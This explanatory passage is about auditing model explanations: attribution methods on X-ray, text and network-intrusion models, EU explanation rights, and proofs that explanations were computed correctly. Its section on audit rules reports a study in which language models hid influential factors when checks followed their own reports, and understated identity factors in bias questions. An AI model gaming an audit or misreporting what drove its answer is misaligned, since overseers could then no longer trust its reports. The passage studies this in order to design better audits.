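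For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and consolidation, in which material such as fluid fills the air spaces, however, the maps overlapped with the standard more than the second group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM located findings better when the networks' confidence was higher. To avoid penalising the maps for wrong diagnoses, the main comparison covered only X-rays on which the networks had detected the finding.

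These results are hard to interpret. For example, the networks detected support devices, such as tubes and wires, very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's top pixel landed on a device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the networks relied on something else in the X-ray or the maps misrepresented what they relied on.

Overlap with a doctor's marking measures whether a map is plausible and whether it locates the disease. It does not establish that the map is faithful, because the doctor marks where the disease is, not what the network used. For example, a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain inserted to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the drain and could score badly. A program that highlighted the middle of the chest in every X-ray could score well for enlarged hearts without examining the network.

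### When the map points to a shortcut

Low-scoring maps are sometimes the most informative. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) studied X-rays from several American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at another source, so a network could predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising where an X-ray came from. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the source, and it was almost always right. Its heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, including the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side.

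Those maps showed what the source-identifying network responded to, not what the pneumonia network had used. The evidence about the pneumonia network came from testing it on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. It did significantly worse on these X-rays in three of five comparisons.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reported a similar problem in models for detecting COVID-19. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also side markers and the edges of the X-rays. When the researchers edited the images, for instance by swapping markers between them, the models' outputs changed. The models also did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. These tests gave stronger evidence than the maps did, as with the tag in the horse pictures.

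Neither case shows how many shortcuts the maps missed. Side markers are easy to recognise as irrelevant once someone notices them, but if a network relied on a hospital's typical contrast settings, its map might highlight the lungs, just as a doctor would expect.

### An audit of small text models

Delaunay compared attribution methods for text on six decision models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The 100 test inputs were 60 sentence pairs in which people had highlighted the words that mattered and 40 artificial emergency notes with known signs of illness. The audit took about 120,000 calls per model. KernelSHAP tried 512 combinations of words for each of two questions per input, whereas removing one word at a time from a 50-word note takes 51 calls per question.

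The extra calls to the model produced better rankings of the words. Delaunay removed the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the fall in the probability of the chosen answer. With KernelSHAP's rankings, the average fall was between 0.48 and 0.60, depending on the model. Shapley-based scores did clearly better than scores from removing one word at a time on this measure, on its log-odds equivalent and on deletion curves. All three measures remove groups of words, which favours methods that also remove words in groups.

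However, removing one word at a time agreed best with people's expectations. In the comparison on one model, Tev1-0.8B, 55% of this method's top words in the emergency notes came from sentences about the signs of illness, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for random rankings. An auditor who chose a method by its agreement with a doctor would have picked the less faithful one.

Delaunay also planted rules in the model's instructions, so that the right answer was known. In one test, the model had to treat a case as an emergency if the note contained either of two code words. Removing one barely changed the output, because the other was still there. Single-word removal therefore identified the code words with a precision of only 64%, and LIME with 74%, while the Shapley-based methods reached 97% to 99%. When the rule required both words, every method reached 96% or 97%.

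But scores for single words cannot distinguish "either word" from "both words", since both rules give the two words equal credit. Four more queries can help. If v is the model's probability of "emergency" with only the listed words present, the auditor calculates

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

In the ideal case, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "either" and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for "both". Delaunay found that the sign was correct in 98% to 100% of cases.

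The test works when the auditor already knows that the rule is either an "and" or an "or", but the sign is less reliable if other kinds of rule are possible. In the loan network, the same calculation for income and district A, for applicants with debt, uses the scores of 101, 100, 001 and 000. It gives −0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which would suggest that either income or district A is enough. In fact, district A is enough only without income.

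Information about how words combine may help some readers predict a model's answers. Delaunay asked four language models to predict Tev1-0.8B's answers on 55 cases with planted rules. The largest of the four was 80% accurate both with no explanation and with word scores alone. Adding the signs for pairs of words raised its accuracy to 98%. Another improved from 75% with no explanation to 96% with both kinds of information, but the other two gained little or nothing. The experiment did not test whether human auditors would benefit.

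Computing time limits how many decisions an auditor can explain with these methods. On a single consumer graphics card, a full KernelSHAP explanation took between 13 and 54 seconds on the faster models and almost five minutes on a slower one. At 54 seconds each, explaining 10,000 decisions would take more than six days.

Some of the audit's most serious findings came from ordinary queries. Asking Nimble-9B two questions in the same request changed 15% of its multiple-choice answers. Rewording a yes/no question about emergencies to exclude urgent but less critical patients raised the accuracy of five larger models by 15 to 25 percentage points. Scores for the words in a patient's note would not have revealed either problem, because both came from how the user asked the question.

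### An audit of intrusion detectors

Intrusion detectors flag possible attacks in computer network traffic, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examined whether attribution methods follow the rules of real traffic. For example, the longest packet in a connection cannot be shorter than the average one, and flags that belong to TCP, a common internet protocol, must be zero in other traffic. A method that changes features separately can easily create records that break these rules.

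The researchers proved that if a method queries detectors only on valid records, two detectors that return the same information on those records get the same explanation. If the method also queries them on invalid records, the explanations can differ even though the detectors treat all valid traffic identically. The loan network had the same problem, since changing h1 altered the Integrated Gradients scores without changing any applicant's result.

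El-Mahmoud and colleagues built "protocol-aware" versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Their LIME draws the protocol and other fixed categories from the training data, varies the numerical features, and repairs any record that breaks a rule. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, they replaced the all-zero baseline with a training record near the detector's decision threshold. They tested the methods on four datasets with a neural network and two models made of decision trees.

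LIME's apparent reliability depended heavily on the records it queried. In six of 12 comparisons, standard LIME returned the same top features on every run, but the protocol-aware version had an average repeatability of only 0.575 in those six cases. Repeatability is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common would score 4/6, or 0.67. The protocol-aware version changed both the sampling and the repairs, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference.

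The choice of queries also affected which method seemed most faithful. The researchers replaced features with their average values and measured how well the attribution scores matched the resulting changes. The table gives the average correlations for the neural network.

| Method | Standard version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
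| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Across all three kinds of classifier, LIME's correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons. Replacing features with averages may itself create impossible traffic, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet measured how often it does. A negative value therefore does not prove that the protocol-aware explanation is worse.

Different combinations of classifier and explanation method agreed only weakly about which features mattered, with an average rank correlation between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the dataset. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since different classifiers may use different features. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed about the same neural network, with a correlation of −0.14 on one dataset. Agreement can also be misleading. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation of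 0.97 on another dataset, partly because they explained the same network and chose their baselines the same way.

In the most practical test, the researchers altered traffic to try to fool the detector and checked whether LIME ranked an altered feature first. Standard LIME did so 6% of the time and the protocol-aware version 15%. The top three included an altered feature 20% of the time with standard LIME and 38% with the protocol-aware version. The protocol-aware version could give an analyst a better starting point, but in most cases its top three would still point only to unaltered features.

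Protocol-aware DeepLIFT took about 7 milliseconds per explanation, while protocol-aware LIME took about 1.7 seconds, a difference that matters when a detector raises thousands of alerts. No analysts took part in the study, so it can't show whether any of these explanations improve their decisions. The paper also omits details needed for exact replication, such as how the researchers divided the data and which random seeds they used.

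### Good for triage, not for clearance

Barez and colleagues conclude that attribution methods help with triage, debugging and initial auditing, but are not enough on their own to explain a model's internal computation. This is mainly because the scores identify influential inputs without showing how the network represents and uses them across its layers. They also point out that the scores from some methods change when the input is altered in ways that have no effect on the model.

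The X-ray cases support the first half of this judgement and show that a suspicious map is a good reason to investigate. Highlighted side markers gave researchers a specific suspicion, which they could then test by editing images. The record is much weaker when triage must also avoid missing problems. Protocol-aware LIME usually ranked some unaltered feature first, and people given saliency maps of photographs were poor at predicting which photographs a classifier would get wrong. An ordinary-looking map is therefore not a good reason to stop investigating.

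In the text audit, Shapley-based scores found nearly all the planted code words but did not show whether the model needed one of them or both. Four extra queries could settle that, but they still showed only how the model behaved, not the computation that produced the behaviour.

Many audits don't need to examine the network's internal computation, because editing an X-ray can show whether a side marker affects the diagnosis. The internal computation matters more when the auditor has to predict how the network will handle inputs that nobody has tried. The same heat map could fit a network that has learned to recognise one hospital's metal token and a network that responds to any lettering, but the first may ignore another hospital's printed label when the second responds to it.

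## When the model's owner supplies the explanation

Most people affected by a model's decision cannot query the model or read its weights. They depend on an explanation from the model's owner, a company or public body that may want to avoid a dispute. European law gives many of these people a right to an explanation but lets the owner decide how to produce it.

### What the law requires

When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases, they can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage with less legal force than the articles.

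The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. But the information the agency later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

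The court held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. The owner must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in terms the person can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. The court added that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is close to a contrastive explanation, but the court did not require it.

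Owners often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. They must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The ruling prevents courts from applying an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

The Vienna court that referred the case had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation. Its expert had proposed giving her a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency must explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the result of the profile actually used, but it did not require the list or any other test.

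Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a separate right that applies even if the decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions with serious effects that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for credit scoring or hiring. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

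It is unclear when this right takes practical effect. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026 for Article 86. But it postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and exempts most high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but people may be unable to use it before December 2027, and a lender that keeps an older system unchanged may be exempt for longer.

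In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. This guidance describes LIME, SHAP and other tools but does not oblige anyone to use them. None of these legal texts requires a particular technique either, so an owner could try to comply with a saliency map, a rule or a list of changes that would have reversed the decision.

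### The conflict-of-interest argument

The loan network refuses applicant 010, who has no debt but lacks enough income and lives outside district A. Either enough income or an address in district A would alone have reversed this decision. The lender can truthfully write, "You would have received the loan if your income had been high enough." This is the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested, but it omits the district.

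Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, turn this problem into a general argument. It concerns explanations of single decisions by models too complicated to read directly:

1. In a dispute, the owner and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests.
2. Many different explanations of the same decision are defensible.
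3. The owner chooses which of them to give.
4. The explanation therefore cannot serve the law's purpose, which is to let people trust a decision with good reason, contest it or do better next time.

The interests of a model's owner and the person seeking an explanation clearly conflict when a refused applicant suspects discrimination and the lender wants to avoid a lawsuit. Bordt and colleagues exclude cooperative cases from their argument, such as a developer looking for faults in its own model or a company working with doctors on a diagnostic tool. Many disputes fall in between. Their paper treats the developer and the user of a model as one party, but in CK's case the phone operator had bought its assessment from another company. An operator that loses good customers because of a faulty score has a reason to want an honest explanation from its supplier.

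Repeated dealings can also give the owner a reason to be honest. Bordt and colleagues accept that an owner has a reputation to lose if it must keep giving explanations that others can test. An applicant who receives one letter can't put the lender's reputation at risk in this way, but a regulator that examines the same lender every year might.

There is strong evidence that a decision can have many defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then explained one of its predictions with four methods. SHAP gave a large score to the person's age, while DiCE, which looks for changes that reverse a decision, gave its largest score to capital gains. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, more than 100 different sets of changes would have reversed the decision for each person.

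An owner can also choose between two equally accurate models based partly on how their explanations look, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this was the reason. On diabetes records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On the credit data, for a typical person, fewer than half of the changes that reversed one model's decision also reversed another model's.

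One objection is that the methods answer different questions, so their disagreement is not a sign of arbitrariness. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is their point, since the owner can pick the question. But they go too far when they conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. Credit can be divided among the inputs in more than one way, but the complete list of sufficient reasons is unique, and so is the complete list of contrastive explanations. For applicant 010, the list of contrastive explanations contains {I} and {P}. An owner who had to give the whole list could not leave out the district. For large models, the list may be too long to compute or read, in which case somebody again has to choose which explanations to give.

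The model's owner currently chooses the explanation method and its settings, because the law does not fix them. Even if a regulator required Shapley values, the lender could still choose whom to compare the applicant with. The table shows the Shapley values of applicant 010's loan score for two comparison groups, assuming that all kinds of applicant within a group are equally common.

| Comparison group | Income | No debt | District |
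|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds of applicant | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| The four kinds outside district A | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |

The address is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with the first group, but it plays no part when the second is used, because everyone in that group also lives outside district A. A lender could defend the second group as a comparison with the applicant's neighbours. Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect on artificial data with two population groups, where changing the comparison group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

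The model's owner currently chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, but a regulator could specify all three in advance. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify a single best choice. A regulator may not need one, since even an imperfect standard would stop the owner from adjusting the method to each applicant, though the owner could still adjust the model.

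The premises don't establish that the explanation fails the law's purpose. The lender's letter to applicant 010 is true, and it tells them one way to get the loan. It might also reveal that the lender had recorded the wrong income, which the applicant could then correct. But it cannot help the applicant discover discrimination by district. Even a poor explanation can be useful evidence. In CK's case, the contradiction between a good score and a refusal gave the Vienna court grounds for suspicion. The premises do establish that nobody should treat an owner's explanation as evidence that the model has no fault the owner would want to hide.

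Bordt and colleagues also make the practical argument that an examiner who can check the owner's explanation does not need it. Checking whether an explanation matches the model requires at least the ability to query the model, and an examiner who can do that can test its decisions for discrimination directly, using data the examiner chooses. Bordt and colleagues do not claim that queries can settle every legal question. They object more to the owner's control of explanation methods than to the methods themselves, and accept that the examiner's tests may resemble those methods, provided that the examiner designs and runs them.

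Besides outside testing, the paper considers models simple enough to read, and suggests banning complicated models where society is unwilling to leave their owners any discretion. It warns that simple models may slow innovation, and reports no known research on how well they work when the owner is uncooperative. Its finding that the GDPR gives no general right to an explanation is out of date, because three years later the Court of Justice recognised one for automated decisions.

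### Catching false answers

Testing a model directly works only if the owner answers honestly. A dishonest owner could show the auditor a different model from the one in use, or return the answer for a different case. The auditors that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained could not reliably detect the second kind of deception, even with access to hidden values.

Decisions that the owner has already sent out are more useful, because the owner cannot change them. Suppose the lender shows the auditor a model that follows the innocent rule "approve if income and no debt". It differs from the real loan network only for applicants 001 and 011. Even if they make up 1% of past applicants, a random sample of 300 decisions will very probably include one. The auditor can submit the same 300 cases to the model the lender showed, and a single mismatch proves that this model did not make all the decisions. The records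 should come from the applicants, since a lender willing to swap models might also edit its files.

Applicants can also compare their explanations. If the lender tells applicant 011 that having no debt was enough for approval, applicant 010, who also has no debt, can disprove this with a refusal letter. The list proposed by the expert in CK's case would have made similar comparisons possible. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object in *ExpProof* that such checks put the whole burden on customers, who would have to collect many decisions and explanations. They also cite a 2024 result by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that auditing local explanations this way is hard. With dozens of features, two applicants are rarely similar enough for one explanation to contradict the other.

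### Proving that the explanation was computed correctly

ExpProof shifts the burden of proof to the model's owner, who must show that each explanation came from the right model and the right calculation. The proof doesn't reveal the model's weights, so it could ease the conflict with trade secrets.

The method combines two tools from cryptography. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The owner publishes a short string of data calculated from the weights, which doesn't reveal them but makes it practically impossible to substitute other weights later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. Yadav and colleagues apply both to LIME:

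1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights. The model's architecture is public, and LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment. The owner also commits to a secret random number.
2. A customer sends in their data and a random number of their own.
3. The two random numbers together determine the points at which LIME queries the model, so neither side can steer the choice.
4. The owner runs the model and LIME, then returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
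5. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

Proofs of this kind are slow, so Yadav and colleagues check a result instead of recomputing it when checking is easier. LIME has to find the weighted sum with the smallest error, where the error includes a penalty on large weights. The owner supplies a second set of numbers from which anyone can calculate a lower limit on that error. If the owner's sum has an error of 10.2 and the limit is 10.1, no other sum can be better by more than 0.1. The proof has to show only that this gap is small enough, rather than that every step of the search was done correctly.

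The researchers tested ExpProof on three income and credit datasets with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 hidden units, and LIME used 300 points per explanation. The researchers also tested BorderLIME, a version for customers whose case is far from the boundary between approval and refusal. Every point near such a case may get the same decision, which leaves LIME nothing to explain. BorderLIME therefore first searches for a close point with the opposite decision and explains that one instead. The table gives the average computational overhead for the neural networks on a server with 64 processors.

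| Cost per explanation | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The customer does very little of the work. The owner would need about eight days to prove 10,000 LIME explanations one after another, which would be feasible for a lender with a network this small. The experiments don't show how long a proof would take for a large image classifier or language model.

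A valid proof stops the owner from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, provided that customers check that the proved decision is the one they received. It also stops the owner from rerunning LIME with different random points until a convenient answer appears. In a case like CK's, a proof tied to the actual refusal would have prevented the agency from explaining a different score.

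But a correct calculation can give a misleading explanation. For applicant 111, LIME gives the district a score of 0 if only the nearest applicants count. A lender could commit to that setting before the first application arrives, and every proof would still be valid. Regulators would have to set LIME's parameters, or at least approve them before the lender commits.

Developers can also build the committed model so that its explanations look harmless even though its decisions are biased. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot prevent this and point to separate research on proving how a model was trained. Their method also rounds the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. If a lender makes its decisions with the unrounded network, the proof applies to a slightly different model.

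### Deciding which factors to check

An auditor rarely has the budget to test every factor, so it may seem sensible to concentrate on those that the owner reports as important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that this rewards silence. They studied language models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor changes one factor several times, records how often the answer changes, and penalises the squared difference between this share and the report. If the factor's true influence is Δ, the report is p and the auditor makes n changes, the average penalty for a checked factor is

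(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is 0 for an honest report. The second comes from chance, so it applies to honest reports too. For example, if a factor changes the answer half the time, three tests can give only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest report of 0.5 never matches the test result exactly. When the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, reporting 0 for every factor avoids all penalties.

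Zhang and colleagues calculated what an agent would report if it sought only to maximize its score, using influences measured on four sets of questions. With proportional checks, the agent hid 36.9% of the factors by reporting them as 0. A bonus for each checked factor that the agent had reported led it to exaggerate factors that had no influence. When the choice of checks did not depend on the report, every report was honest. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report made about 98% of reports honest, without requiring more checks.

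However, the 10% figure is not a safe rule for every audit. Suppose there are five factors, of which two each change the answer half the time and three never do. The auditor can make only one check, with three tests. The formulas in the paper give these average penalties.

| Share of checks independent of the report | Honest report | Reporting 0 for everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.078 | 0.013 |
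| 50% | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| 100% | 0.033 | 0.133 |

In this example, the owner does better by being honest only if at least 46% of the checks are independent. The 10% share probably worked in the experiments because most of the influential factors changed the answer every time, so chance error could not cause an honest report to be penalized. Running 30 tests per check instead of three has a similar effect, lowering the required share in the example to about 8%. The paper's theorem also compares honesty only with hiding everything. Zhang and colleagues used numerical tests to look for half-truths that would benefit the owner more than honesty, and found none once the independent share reached 10%.

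Given a table of the expected rewards, five commercial language models nearly always chose to hide the factors under proportional checks and to report honestly under independent ones. Their choices followed the incentives much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule. Even without such incentives, the models often understated the influence of race, gender and other identity factors in questions about social bias.

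A company that faces fines has more reason than a language model to work out what an audit rule rewards, although nobody has tested this result on companies. An auditor of the loan network should therefore sometimes check the district even if the lender never mentions it. The check has to use applicants whose decisions can change with the district. Changing only the district never reverses the approval of applicant 111, so an honest report for this applicant would give the district an influence of 0, and the check would confirm it.

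### Access to the weights or control of the tests

Auditors negotiating with an owner may have to decide what to ask for first. Judging from the loan network, control over the tests can matter more than access to the weights.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| The lender's explanation of 111 | Nothing beyond what the lender chose to report |
| The weights, but only the lender's choice of applicant, method and baseline | The lender calculated the scores for 111 correctly |
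| Queries, with a free choice of applicants | The decision changes with the district between 010 and 011 |
| The weights and a free choice of tests | The complete rule, with a proof that it covers every applicant |

An auditor in the second row could have every weight and still have to report that Integrated Gradients from baseline 000 gives the district a score of 0. ExpProof offers much the same assurance for LIME without revealing any weights. An auditor in the third row needs only two honest answers to find that the district matters.

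The weights become more useful when the auditor doesn't know which inputs to try. With the weights of a small network, a solver can search every case for one in which the address changes the decision. Bordt and colleagues expect that an examiner with the source code and training data could run many powerful tests, including retraining the system with other settings. They doubt that examiners will often have the staff to do this for a system built by a large team. An examiner with this access might also find that the lender chose its network from several equally accurate ones, and still have no grounds for calling the choice improper.

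Even with access to the weights, an auditor could be misled, because the owner could hand over a different network from the one that made the decisions. A public commitment would help here too. The auditor could check the weights against the commitment, and applicants could check that their decisions came from the committed model.
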